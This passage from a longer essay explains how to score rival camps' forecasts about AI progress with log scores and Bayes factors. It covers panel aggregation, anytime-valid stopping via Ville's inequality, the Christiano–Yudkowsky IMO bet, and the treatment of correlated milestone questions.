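| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| 10,000, after a preparatory phase | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

With a prior variance of 1, the line beats the constant by a factor of about 13. With a variance of 10,000, the constant beats the line by a factor of about 7, although the data are the same and the constant is wrong. Slopes of 100 or −100 are unremarkable under the larger variance, so the line's early forecasts spread their probability over a very wide range. Raising the variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times as wide, which lowers the line's log score by about 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100. The quadratic curve has two such coefficients and loses about twice as much. Widening the prior further would increase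 the loss without limit.

The problem is milder with yes/no data. Fong and Holmes tested whether a measure of family history of diabetes improved predictions of 332 yes/no outcomes in a medical data set. The marginal likelihood favored including it by about 1.1 nats. When they multiplied the prior variance by ten, the advantage disappeared, although the posterior for the effect of family history looked the same under both priors.

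Fong and Holmes propose to start scoring only after a preparatory phase, in which the model learns from some of the data, and they suggest using 10% or 50% of it. In the regression, the line then scores best under all three priors, and its score hardly depends on which prior is used. However, the score is no longer fully coherent, because the total now depends on which observations went into the preparation. To address this, Fong and Holmes average over many random splits.

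Lotfi and colleagues make a broader criticism. Many people use the marginal likelihood to predict which model will do best on new data after training, but the model it favors can keep predicting worse than the alternative for a long time. To show this, they generated 100 noisy observations from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They compared a model that allowed all nine frequencies with one that allowed only the lowest three. The marginal likelihood favored the smaller model by about 25 nats, even though that model could not represent the true curve.

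The larger model predicted poorly at first because its prior put the strength of the high-frequency waves much too high. After about 50 observations it predicted the next one better than the smaller model did, but its earlier losses meant that its total log score would not have caught up until 297 observations. Between those points, anyone who chose by marginal likelihood would have picked the model that predicted worse. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior that matched the true strengths of the waves, it predicted well from the start.

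The conditional marginal likelihood, a partial remedy, also leaves out the early terms. The nine-frequency model won by about 17 nats when scoring began only after it had learned from most of the data.

### Why camps should keep their first forecasts

Applying the same remedy to camps, by ignoring their first ten or twenty forecasts, would discard the forecasts that show each camp's outlook most clearly. If both camps learn from events, their later forecasts will become more alike, and a comparison that starts late will show little difference between them.

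Suppose there are 20 similar yes/no questions, and the answer is yes to seven of the first ten and seven of the last ten. Camp A starts as if it had already seen eight yes answers and two no answers, and camp B as if it had seen two yes and eight no. For each new question, each camp's probability of yes is the share of yes among all the answers so far, imaginary and real. Their forecasts for the first question are therefore 80% and 20%. By the eleventh, they are 75% and 45%.

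Over all 20 questions, the Bayes factor is about 32 in favor of camp A, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. The first ten questions supply a factor of 14.3 and the last ten a factor of only 2.2. If the organizers treated the first ten as preparation and left them out of the score, they would report only the 2.2, which Jeffreys thought barely worth mentioning. Camp B would get credit for forecasts it made only after correcting its view in light of the earlier outcomes.

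Lotfi and colleagues think the marginal likelihood is the right tool for testing fixed hypotheses but often the wrong one for choosing a trained model. Their example of a fixed hypothesis is general relativity, which fitted Mercury's odd orbit and could not have fitted many others. Rival explanations, such as an undiscovered planet, could have fitted many different orbits and so gave less probability to the real one. Nobody would want to test these theories by first fitting each one to the orbit.

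The dispute between the camps is mostly about whether one outlook anticipated events better than the other. For someone who only wants to know whose forecasts to use next year, the later scores are more informative. Fong and Holmes suggest that analysts may want to report the preparatory score as well, as a judgment on the prior, but advise against using it to evaluate the model. The camps disagree about the prior itself, so the full score should be the main result.

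The reasons for dropping early forecasts are also weaker for camps. A model with a very wide prior can lose any number of bits before it has learned anything, whereas a camp with no idea about a yes/no question can say 50% and lose exactly one. Averaging over random splits isn't possible, because people forecast each question once, with what they knew at the time. Camps might still do badly at first because their members aren't used to stating probabilities. Practice questions on unrelated subjects would help, and the organizers could then score every forecast about AI.

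## How a camp could be scored over many questions

Two camps could forecast the same questions, using each answer to update their later forecasts. Dawid's "no peeping" rule requires them to make each forecast before anyone sees its outcome.

### The procedure

1. Each camp names who speaks for it: either one person, or a panel with a fixed rule for combining its members' forecasts.
2. The camps agree on a list of yes/no questions. Each question has a closing date, a source that will settle the answer, and a referee in case of dispute.
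3. Both camps submit a sealed probability for every question on the list.
4. When a question resolves, the organizers publish the answer and score the last probability that each camp registered before the closing date.
5. Both camps may then revise their forecasts for all the questions that are still open.
6. The organizers add the new log scores to each camp's total.
7. Readers convert the difference between the totals into a Bayes factor and multiply their own prior odds by it.

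Sealed forecasts prevent copying. Otherwise, a camp that had fallen behind could copy its rival, get a factor of exactly 1 on every later question, and stop falling further behind without having learned anything. Forecasts also have to close before the answer starts to leak out. If the camps could revise until the evening before a product launch, both might say 99%, and the question would provide almost no evidence.

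The list of questions doesn't have to be complete at the start. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, notes that people testing a forecaster can choose each test after seeing the result of the last one, as long as they commit to it before its outcome. So the organizers could add questions as new AI systems appear, but they can't let anyone withdraw a question once the answer begins to look bad for one side.

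### A bet with one question

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, once did this with a single question. They disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, and in November 2021 they looked for a question on which they expected different outcomes. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

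A yes would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, because 0.16/0.08 = 2. A no would multiply the odds in Christiano's favor by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.10. Christiano said Yudkowsky would gain one bit of "epistemic credit" for a yes, while he himself would gain an eighth of a bit for a no. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI reported gold-medal results, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes, which gave Yudkowsky the one bit.

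Yudkowsky noticed that the official challenge would accept only an AI that its developers had released as open source before the contest, so he reworded his forecast to cover any AI with the ability, even if it didn't qualify for the challenge.

A commenter objected that doubling the odds was far too much, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which is 7% of a bit. Christiano mostly agreed. He still thought doubling was a natural rule, but the bet compared a few hours of each person's thought, while readers wanted to know whose model of AI was better. The Bayes factor of 2 is correct for the two forecasts, but how much of it applies to the two outlooks depends on how closely each forecast followed from its outlook, which the score can't measure.

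### Who speaks for a camp

A single spokesperson is the simplest choice. One person can revise quickly and can try to keep all the forecasts consistent. But the score then also measures that person's skill and effort. If the concerned camp chose a superforecaster and the skeptical camp chose a busy professor, the concerned camp might win for reasons unrelated to AI.

A panel reduces this problem, but the result depends on how the organizers combine its members' forecasts. Suppose four members say 1% and one says 46%. The average is 10% and the median is 1%. If the event happens, the average gave that outcome ten times the probability the median did. If it doesn't, the median gave that outcome 1.1 times the probability the average did. The median represents the typical member and ignores a single extreme forecast, whether it is a typing error or a real insight.

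Medians also have a less obvious problem. Suppose a camp's three members forecast whether a company will release a certain system by June and whether a legislature will pass a certain law by December. Each member thinks the two events are independent.

| | Release | Law | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Second member | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Third member | 10% | 90% | 9% |
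| Median | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Average | 63.3% | 63.3% | 33% |

The medians contradict each other. If two events each have a 90% chance, the chance of both is at least 80%, so no joint distribution can give 90%, 90% and 9%. Each member's probabilities are consistent, but a different member supplies the middle value for each question. The averages don't have this problem, because an average of joint distributions is also a joint distribution.

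If a camp gives one forecast per question, each made after the previous answer is known, its forecasts always fit some joint distribution, even if they are medians. But the contradiction can still affect the score. Suppose both events happen. If the organizers ask about the release first and the law afterwards, the median camp's likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If they ask one question about both events, it is 9%. The way the organizers split the questions would change the camp's likelihood by a factor of nine.

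An average avoids this only if its weights change as answers arrive. After the release, Bayes' rule changes the weights from one third each to about 47% for each of the two members who gave it 90% and 5% for the one who gave it 10%. The camp's forecast for the law then becomes 52%. The product of the camp's two forecasts, 0.633 × 0.521, is 33%, which matches its forecast for both events happening. If the organizers went back to equal weights for every question, the product would be 40%.

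*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that a betting market can automatically produce a Bayesian average of its traders' probabilities. The traders use Kelly betting, each staking the share of wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of that wealth. The market price is then the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. When an event happens, the wealth of a trader who gave it probability p is multiplied by p divided by the market price, exactly as Bayes' rule would change that trader's weight.

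Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders who started with equal wealth and never changed their forecasts. After an event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those with forecasts near two thirds. The distribution of wealth closely matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started by treating every probability as equally likely. The market price therefore adjusted to the outcomes even though each trader's forecast stayed fixed.

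They also prove that the average's total log score is never worse than any member's by more than ln(1/w), where w is that member's starting weight. For a panel of 20 with equal weights, the limit is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, regardless of the outcomes or the length of the record. But 3.0 nats is a factor of 20 in likelihood, so over a short record a camp could lower its score substantially by including many poor forecasters.

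The average with changing weights seems the best choice for a comparison meant to produce a Bayes factor. Its drawback for judging camps is that the weight moves over time toward the members who forecast best, and they may not be typical of the camp. If one member of the skeptical panel thinks like the concerned camp and keeps being right, the skeptical panel will end up making the concerned camp's forecasts. The organizers should therefore publish the members' individual scores as well.

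### A ledger of five questions

Here are five imaginary questions, each scored as soon as its answer is known.

| Question | Camp A's probability of yes | Camp B's probability of yes | Answer | Factor for camp A | Bayes factor so far | Camp A's lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | Yes | 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | No | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | Yes | 1.5 | 1.575 | 0.66 |
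| 4 | 30% | 30% | Yes | 1 | 1.575 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | No | 2 | 3.15 | 1.66 |

On the second question, both camps thought "no" was the likelier answer, and they were right. The odds still shift toward camp B, because it gave "no" a probability of 80%, while camp A gave it 60%. On the fourth question, both camps gave the actual outcome the same low probability, so their scores drop equally and the odds between them don't change.

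The fifth question contributes the most to the Bayes factor. Camp A gave the actual answer only 40%, but that was twice camp B's 20%. If the answer had been yes, the final Bayes factor would have been 1.18 instead of 3.15.

Camp A's total log score is −4.46 bits and camp B's is −6.12. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored −5 bits, so about two thirds of camp A's lead comes from camp B scoring below that baseline, and the rest from camp A scoring above it.

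A reader who started with even odds would now give camp A a 76% chance of being the better model, but a Bayes factor of 3.15 is barely worth mentioning on Jeffreys's scale.

### How many questions it takes

The number of questions needed depends mostly on how much the camps disagree. Suppose camp A's probabilities are exactly right and camp B always says 50%. If camp A says 60%, it gains ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 nats when the event happens and loses 0.223 nats when it doesn't. On average it gains

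$$0.6 \times 0.182 - 0.4 \times 0.223 \approx 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

If camp A's forecast matches the true probabilities, its average gain in log score over camp B per question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of camp B's forecast from the truth. A Bayes factor of 20 is a lead of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so dividing 3.0 by the average gain gives the approximate number of questions needed to reach that lead.

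| Camp A's forecast (true) | Camp B's forecast | Expected gain per question (nats) | Independent questions for an expected factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.005 | 598 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 149 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | 36 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 8 |

Near 50%, the expected gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so halving the gap between the camps requires about four times as many questions. The same gap produces a larger expected gain when the event is unlikely. If camp A correctly says 12% and camp B says 2%, the expected gain is 0.120 nats, and about 25 questions are enough. For forecasts like those of Christiano and Yudkowsky, it would take about 87 questions if the true chance is 16%.

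The totals also vary a lot. In the 60% case, the expected lead after 149 questions is 3.0 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.4. About half the time the Bayes factor would be below 20, and about 12% of the time camp B would be level or ahead, even though camp A's probabilities were exactly right on every question. In the 90% case, the factor after eight questions would be 110 if camp A had no misses, 12 if it had one, and 1.4 if it had two.

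These figures assume that the answers are independent and that one camp has the right probabilities. If the true chance were 55%, halfway between the camps' 60% and 50%, neither camp could expect to gain on the other, and no number of questions would reliably separate them.

Organizers therefore have reason to look for questions on which the camps strongly disagree. Ten questions on which the camps forecast 90% and 50% would provide more evidence than 150 on which they forecast 60% and 50%. The organizers can choose questions this way without favoring either side, as long as they choose before the answers are known.

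### Stopping at any time

People will look at the totals after every question, and whichever camp is ahead will be tempted to declare the contest over. Many statistical methods give misleading results when used this way. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, simulated 10,000 forecasting rounds and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each one. The interval was reliable at any single round, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once rose well above 5% and kept rising.

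Bayes factors are safer. Suppose camp B's forecasts are the true probabilities, given everything that has happened so far. If camp B says q and camp A says p, the expected factor for camp A on the next question is

$$q \cdot \frac{p}{q} + (1-q) \cdot \frac{1-p}{1-q} = p + (1-p) = 1$$

Whatever camp A says, the expected next value of its Bayes factor equals the current value. A sequence with this property is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game.

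Now suppose camp A's supporters plan to stop as soon as the factor reaches 20. Nobody can make a fair game favorable by choosing when to quit, so the expected factor when they stop is still at most 1. If they reach 20 with probability c, those cases alone contribute at least 20c to the expected value. Therefore 20c can't be more than 1, and c is at most 1 in 20. The same argument works for any threshold k:

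$$P(\text{camp A's Bayes factor ever reaches } k) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It applies to the whole future of the contest, so supporters can check the score as often as they like. If camp B always says 50%, correctly, and camp A always says 60%, the actual chance of ever reaching 20 is between 1 in 24 and 1 in 20. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that remain valid no matter when someone decides to stop.

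In the ledger, camp A's factor reached 3.15. If camp B's forecasts had been the true probabilities, the chance of camp A's factor getting that high at some point would have been at most 32%.

Dawid and Vovk suggest using the inverse of the highest factor so far to measure how badly a forecaster disagrees with the outcomes. A peak of 40 would give 1/40, which remains a good reason to be wary of camp B even if the factor later falls to 5. But 5 is the right factor for updating the odds between the camps, because the later outcomes are evidence too.

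### Winnings as evidence

Shafer proposes that scientists report the results of bets like those of Dawid and Vovk's gambler instead of the usual significance tests. A critic bets against someone's probabilities, and the "betting score" is the factor by which the critic multiplies the money risked. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

He shows that every such bet is equivalent to a rival forecast. If the critic's payoff for an outcome is S and the forecaster gave that outcome probability P, then the values of S × P across all outcomes form a probability distribution, which is the rival forecast. The betting score is the likelihood ratio of the rival forecast to the original. Camp A doesn't need to bet any money, since any forecast that differs from camp B's already specifies a bet against camp B.

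An ordinary test at the 5% level is also an all-or-nothing bet. It pays 20 times the stake if the result falls in a region the forecaster gave a 5% chance, and nothing otherwise. A critic who staked their whole fortune on one such bet after another would soon be broke. Evidence can build up if each bet pays something whatever the result.

Shafer also explains that a critic who wants this fortune to grow as fast as possible should bet according to their actual beliefs, which is another way of saying that the log score is proper.

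Betting also makes it easier to see through selective reporting. Suppose someone divides the questions into 20 topics, starts a separate $1 bet on each, and announces that camp A multiplied its money by 20 on one of them. If camp A lost everything on the other 19, it has $20 after staking $20, which is no evidence.

A large betting score counts against the forecasts that lost the bet, but it isn't always evidence for the winner's view of the world. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, illustrate this with a study that used file-compression programs such as zip to test random number generators. Truly random bits can't be expected to compress. Shortening a string by 10 bits corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2^10, or 1,024, against randomness, but nobody would conclude from this that zip describes how the generator works.

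Chugg and colleagues conclude that evidence against one hypothesis is evidence for its rival only when the rival is a serious claim about the world. Camp A's forecasts meet this condition if they follow from its view of AI. If camp A hired good forecasters who don't share that view, a large Bayes factor would still discredit camp B's probabilities but would do little to support camp A's outlook.

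### When neither camp is right

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if camp B's forecasts are exactly right, and hardly anyone believes that about either camp. Suppose again that the true chance is always 55%, camp A says 60% and camp B says 50%. The camps are equally accurate, but each has roughly a one-in-five chance that its Bayes factor against the other will reach 20 at some point in the first 150 questions. A factor of 20 would correctly indicate that the losing camp's probabilities were wrong, but the winning camp's would be just as wrong.

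Choe and Ramdas developed a method for judging whether one forecaster is better than another on average. For each question, they take the difference between the two scores. They then calculate a range for the average expected difference so far, with at least a 95% chance that the range is correct at every point in the record. They assume nothing about how the outcomes arise or how the forecasters work, so the true probabilities may change at any time and either forecaster may be wrong.

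The method requires a limit on the difference between two scores, which the log score doesn't have. Choe and Ramdas suggest capping the penalty for a wrong forecast, but note that the score is then no longer proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5% might do better by saying 0%. The limits of 1% and 99% described earlier would avoid this problem, because they cap the reward for an extreme forecast as well as the penalty.

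Choe and Ramdas tried the method on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the forecasts of the news site FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from betting odds. The betting odds had a better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 per game on average. The method could detect such a tiny difference only because there were so many games.

Camps will have far fewer questions, and the method's weaker assumptions mean it needs more of them than a Bayes factor does. Choe and Ramdas also provide a measure of evidence that one forecaster is better on average. When this measure reaches 20, it has the same 1-in-20 guarantee as a Bayes factor of 20. With the Brier score and the best value of the method's tuning constant, it would take about 57 questions to reach 20 when camp A correctly says 90% and camp B says 50%, while the Bayes factor takes about 8. If camp A instead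 correctly says 60%, the measure would take about 1,300 questions and the Bayes factor 149. With a few dozen questions, the method probably can't separate the camps unless they disagree sharply.

Some earlier tests can lead to a wrong conclusion because they check only whether one forecaster was ever expected to do better than the other. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. Such a test would eventually favor the Sunday forecaster. Similarly, a camp that was slightly better on questions about chip exports and much worse on everything else could claim a statistically significant result.

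Which forecaster scores better on average can change over time. In one simulation, one forecaster did better between rounds 2,000 and 6,000, and the other did better after that. The evidence for the first forecaster grew large and then disappeared. A camp might do well while AI progress is steady and badly once it speeds up, so the organizers should publish the whole history of the score along with the final total.

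Both this method and Ville's inequality work best when each forecast takes account of all the earlier answers. Questions about AI often stay open for a year or more while many others resolve, so the comparison would be harder if the camps submitted all their forecasts at the start and never revised them. Choe and Ramdas offer more cautious versions of their method for forecasts made several rounds ahead, but call finding a more powerful one a challenging open problem. Asking the camps to update their open forecasts each time an answer arrives is much easier.

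## Questions whose answers depend on each other

A camp's log scores add up to the logarithm of its likelihood only if each forecast takes account of the earlier answers. Surveys rarely meet this condition, because they usually collect all the probabilities at once and nobody revises them. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk stopped updating on 31 October of that year, although they had forecast events as late as 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists their separate probabilities for four AI results, all of which depended partly on the general pace of progress.

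When a forecaster gives a separate probability for each question before learning any answers, adding the log scores generally gives the right total only if the forecaster thinks the questions are independent, so that learning some answers wouldn't change the forecasts for the rest. If a camp thinks the answers are linked, the sum gives it a likelihood that doesn't match its own beliefs.

### Four milestones in a fast or slow world

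Suppose the camps forecast four AI milestones, and both think the outcomes depend on how fast the field is moving. In a "fast" world, each milestone has an 80% chance, independently of the others. In a "slow" world, each has a 2% chance. The camps disagree only about how likely the fast world is. Camp A gives it 30%, and camp B gives it 10%.

Each camp's probability for a single milestone is an average over the two worlds:

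$$\text{A: } 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 25.4\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 9.8\%$$

All four milestones happen. The ratio of the separate forecasts is about 2.59, and multiplying it by itself for all four gives about 45 to 1 in favor of camp A. But the camps' beliefs also imply a probability for all four milestones together:

$$\text{A: } 0.3 \times 0.8^4 + 0.7 \times 0.02^4 \approx 12.3\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.1 \times 0.8^4 + 0.9 \times 0.02^4 \approx 4.1\%$$

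The correct Bayes factor is therefore 3. A reader who started with even odds should now give camp A a 75% probability, but the separate forecasts would have given 98%.

Multiplying the separate forecasts puts the probability of reaching all four milestones at 0.42% for camp A and 0.009% for camp B. These figures are lower than what the camps believe by a factor of 30 for camp A and about 444 for camp B. The error is larger for camp B because its forecasts would have risen more after the first success.

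If the camps revise after each answer, the factors multiply to 3:

| Milestone | A's probability of the fast world beforehand | A's forecast | B's probability of the fast world beforehand | B's forecast | Factor for A | Bayes factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25.4% | 10% | 9.8% | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 94.5% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 65.7% | 1.15 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 99.4% | 79.6% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
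| 4 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | over 99.9% | 80.0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |

### Why the evidence stops growing

A success is 40 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, so a single success raises camp B's probability of the fast world from 10% to 82%. After two successes, both camps are almost certain that the world is fast. Further milestones can't separate them, because they always agreed about what would happen in a fast world.

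If F is the probability of the observed answers in the fast world and S is their probability in the slow world, the Bayes factor is

$$\frac{0.3F + 0.7S}{0.1F + 0.9S}$$

Whatever the answers are, this ratio lies between 0.7/0.9 and 0.3/0.1, so no number of milestones could favor camp A by more than a factor of 3, or camp B by more than about 1.29. Twenty successes in a row would still favor camp A by a factor of 3, while the separate forecasts would give a factor of about 190 million.

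Many questions about one underlying trend can therefore amount to little more than one observation. Dawid gives a similar example with measurements that share an unknown mean and a variance, and in which every pair has the same correlation. Their average doesn't converge on the true mean, as it would if they were independent. If the correlation is 0.5, even an endless series locates the mean no better than two independent measurements would. If it is 0.8, the series is equivalent to only 1.25 independent measurements. Dawid points out that forecasts of the next measurement still become nearly as good as possible, so a long run of good forecasts can leave the underlying quantity quite uncertain.

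Treating linked questions as independent also removes the protection against false alarms. Suppose camp B's beliefs are exactly right and there are 20 such milestones. There is a 10% chance that the world is fast, and in that case the separate forecasts will almost certainly favor camp A by more than 1,000 to 1. With properly updated forecasts, Ville's inequality limits the chance of such a result to 0.1%.

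### Wrong winners and missed evidence

Treating linked questions as independent doesn't always exaggerate the lead of the right camp. It can also pick the wrong one:

| Milestones that happen | Bayes factor for A from separate forecasts | Correct Bayes factor for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| One | 1.47 | 0.86 |
| Two | 4.59 | 2.74 |
| Three | 14.4 | 3.00 |
| Four | 45.1 | 3.00 |

If only one of the four milestones happens, the separate forecasts favor camp A. But that outcome would be unusual in a fast world, so the correct Bayes factor is about 1.16 in favor of camp B.

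The error can also hide strong evidence. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, describe two forecasters who give a coin a two-thirds chance of heads. One thinks the coin is biased and its tosses are independent. The other thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. Their forecasts are identical for each toss considered separately, so their separate scores always tie. But the first forecaster gives four tails in a row a probability of 1/81, while the second gives it 1/3, which is 27 times as high. One head and one tail would refute the second forecaster.

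Suppose a third camp, C, also gives each milestone 25.4% but considers the milestones independent. Its separate scores tie with camp A's whatever happens. But the correct Bayes factor favors camp A by about 30 to 1 if all four milestones happen, and camp C by about 7 to 1 if exactly one does. The two camps disagree about whether AI progress has a common cause, which might matter a great deal for a forecast of catastrophe, and their separate scores provide no evidence about it.

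### Good separate forecasts with poor joint ones

Forecasters who do equally well on single questions can differ widely in their joint distributions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, compared seven methods of training neural networks on artificial classification problems. They measured how much log score each method lost relative to a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. On single predictions, the average losses ranged only from 0.122 to 0.130, and every method was right about 79% of the time. On batches of ten predictions scored jointly, the losses ranged from 0.95 to 1.38. Two of the methods were identical except that one added a random function to each network, as a kind of prior. They scored almost the same on single predictions, but their joint losses were 1.02 and 1.36.

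The difference also affected decisions. When the methods chose actions repeatedly and learned from the rewards, their success was closely related to their joint scores but not significantly related to their scores on single predictions. Osband and colleagues explain why with a fair coin and a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Each has a 50% chance of heads on its first toss, but someone who wants as many heads as possible should start with the second coin, because one toss shows whether to keep using it.

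Wang and colleagues (2021), cited by Wen and colleagues, concluded that in practice joint log scores "provide little new information beyond marginal likelihoods", meaning the scores of the separate predictions. This may well be true when the test questions have little to do with each other. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) considers a bag of many coins, each with its own unknown bias. If someone tosses a few coins drawn at random, hardly any coin comes up twice, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores almost as well as one who learns from the tosses. In one of the paper's simulations, 10,000 scattered test cases did not clearly separate the best possible forecaster from one who always said 50%, but ten were enough when they all came from the same two points.

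Joint scores therefore matter most when the questions are closely linked, as questions about AI progress probably are.

### Revising after every answer

The simplest remedy is to have both camps revise their forecasts after each answer, as in the procedure described earlier. The organizers then don't need to know how the questions are linked, because each camp accounts for the links itself.

This takes a lot of participants' time, perhaps over many years, and some drop out. It also requires each camp to understand how the questions are linked, even though nobody asks about the links directly. Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for a forecaster who keeps a summary of the past and updates it after each outcome. If the forecaster's remaining one-step-ahead forecasts lose at most ε nats in total compared with perfect updating, the summary must contain all but ε nats of the information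 that the past gives about the future outcomes jointly. A panel that remembers only its latest list of separate probabilities will usually have lost some of that information.

Revising can even make forecasts worse if the camp's model is wrong. *Better together?* gives an example in which a model assumes that observations have a variance of 1 around an unknown mean. Its prior for the mean also has a variance of 1, so its initial forecast has a variance of 2. If the observations really have a variance of 2, that forecast is already perfect. As the model learns the mean, its forecasts become too narrow, and it eventually scores about 0.15 nats per observation worse than if it had never updated. A camp could likewise update too much on a few early answers. Its lower score would then be fair, because the comparison also tests how the camp learns.

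News that isn't on the list of questions is a harder problem. Suppose a leaked report convinces both camps that the world is fast before any of the four milestones has resolved. Both revise their forecasts to 80%, so the factor for every milestone is 1, and the final Bayes factor is 1 instead of 3. Camp A gets no credit for having expected a fast world more than camp B did, because no question covered it. The organizers could preserve some of that credit by scoring the forecast each camp registered just after the previous answer and ignoring later revisions. This would preserve a factor of 2.59 in the example, but it would sometimes mean scoring camps on forecasts they no longer held.

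### Asking for conditional probabilities

The camps could instead state at the start how each answer would change their other forecasts. Camp A would give the second milestone a 75.7% chance if the first happens and an 8.3% chance if it doesn't. The organizers could then calculate the joint probability of any combination of outcomes without going back to the participants, and later news couldn't affect it.

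People can answer such questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 when the organizers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. But a full set for 20 questions would contain more than a million forecasts, as with the complete strategies described earlier. The answers also have to be consistent. If camp A said 60% and 20% instead of 75.7% and 8.3%, its answers would imply a 30% chance for the second milestone, which contradicts its separate forecast of 25.4%.

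An easier method is to ask how many of the four milestones will happen. Each camp gives five probabilities, one for each count from zero to four. Camp A's would be about 65%, 6%, 5%, 12% and 12%, which shows that it expects the milestones to succeed or fail together. If all four happen, this question alone gives the correct factor of 3. The count loses no evidence here because both camps consider the milestones interchangeable. If one were much easier than the others, the count would leave out some of the evidence in which ones happened.

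### Choosing questions from separate domains

Adding the separate scores is nearly correct if the questions have little to do with each other, but such questions are hard to find. Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) rank different models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Questions about mathematics and coding are therefore much less independent than they seem.

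Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Correlations between models' scores also differ from correlations between forecasters' surprises. If both camps correctly expect steady improvement, only departures from it will affect their relative scores.

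The organizers could also ask about legislation, chip exports or public opinion, but there is less reason to expect the camps to disagree about questions further from AI capabilities and their dangers. And if the camps disagree only about one trend, as in the fast and slow worlds, no choice of questions can provide more evidence than the trend itself.

Unrelated questions also can't show whether a camp understands how events are connected, and questions about a single subject can't show whether it wrongly treats separate subjects as connected. Osband and colleagues show that if all the tosses come from one coin, a forecaster who wrongly believes that every coin in the bag has the same bias will do as well as anyone. They recommend picking two random points at a time and drawing test cases repeatedly from those two. For the camps, this suggests choosing pairs of subjects, asking several questions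 about each, and scoring the answers jointly.

If joint scoring is too much work, the organizers can count just one question from each linked group. In the example, this loses little, giving 2.59 out of a possible 3. They would have to choose the question in advance. A milestone resolves as soon as it happens, but a failure is only certain at the deadline, so counting whichever question resolved first would favor the camp that expected more successes.

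### Fitting a model of the shared factor

An analyst who has only the separate forecasts can try to use a statistical model to estimate how the answers depend on each other. For AI benchmarks, a model with one shared factor fits surprisingly well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one weighted combination of scores accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 AI models on five benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a more recent set of frontier models.

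Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number and predicts most of the individual scores well. The remaining variation is partly systematic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a smaller second component, common in Anthropic's Claude models, that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. After an unexpectedly high coding score, a statistical model with only one factor would also predict higher mathematics scores, and would sometimes be wrong.

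The larger problem is that the analyst's assumptions enter the score. Suppose the analyst knows that camp A said 25.4%, camp B said 9.8%, and all four milestones happened. The analyst assumes that there are two worlds and that each milestone has an 80% chance in the fast one, but has to guess its chance in the slow one:

| Assumed chance of each milestone in the slow world | Implied Bayes factor for A |
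|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 4.2 |
| 9% | 20 |

All four assumptions fit the camps' separate forecasts exactly, so those forecasts can't show which assumption is right. If camp B's 9.8% forecast assumes a 9% chance in the slow world, camp B must have thought a fast world very unlikely, and the successes count heavily against camp B. An analyst who uses a shared-factor model should therefore report a range of Bayes factors, and ideally ask each camp for at least one conditional forecast to narrow the range.

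## Camps that make few forecasts

A camp that answers no questions has a total log score of zero. On yes/no questions that is the highest possible score, and a camp that answers can match it only by being completely certain and right every time. If the organizers ranked camps by total score alone, the best strategy would be to submit nothing.

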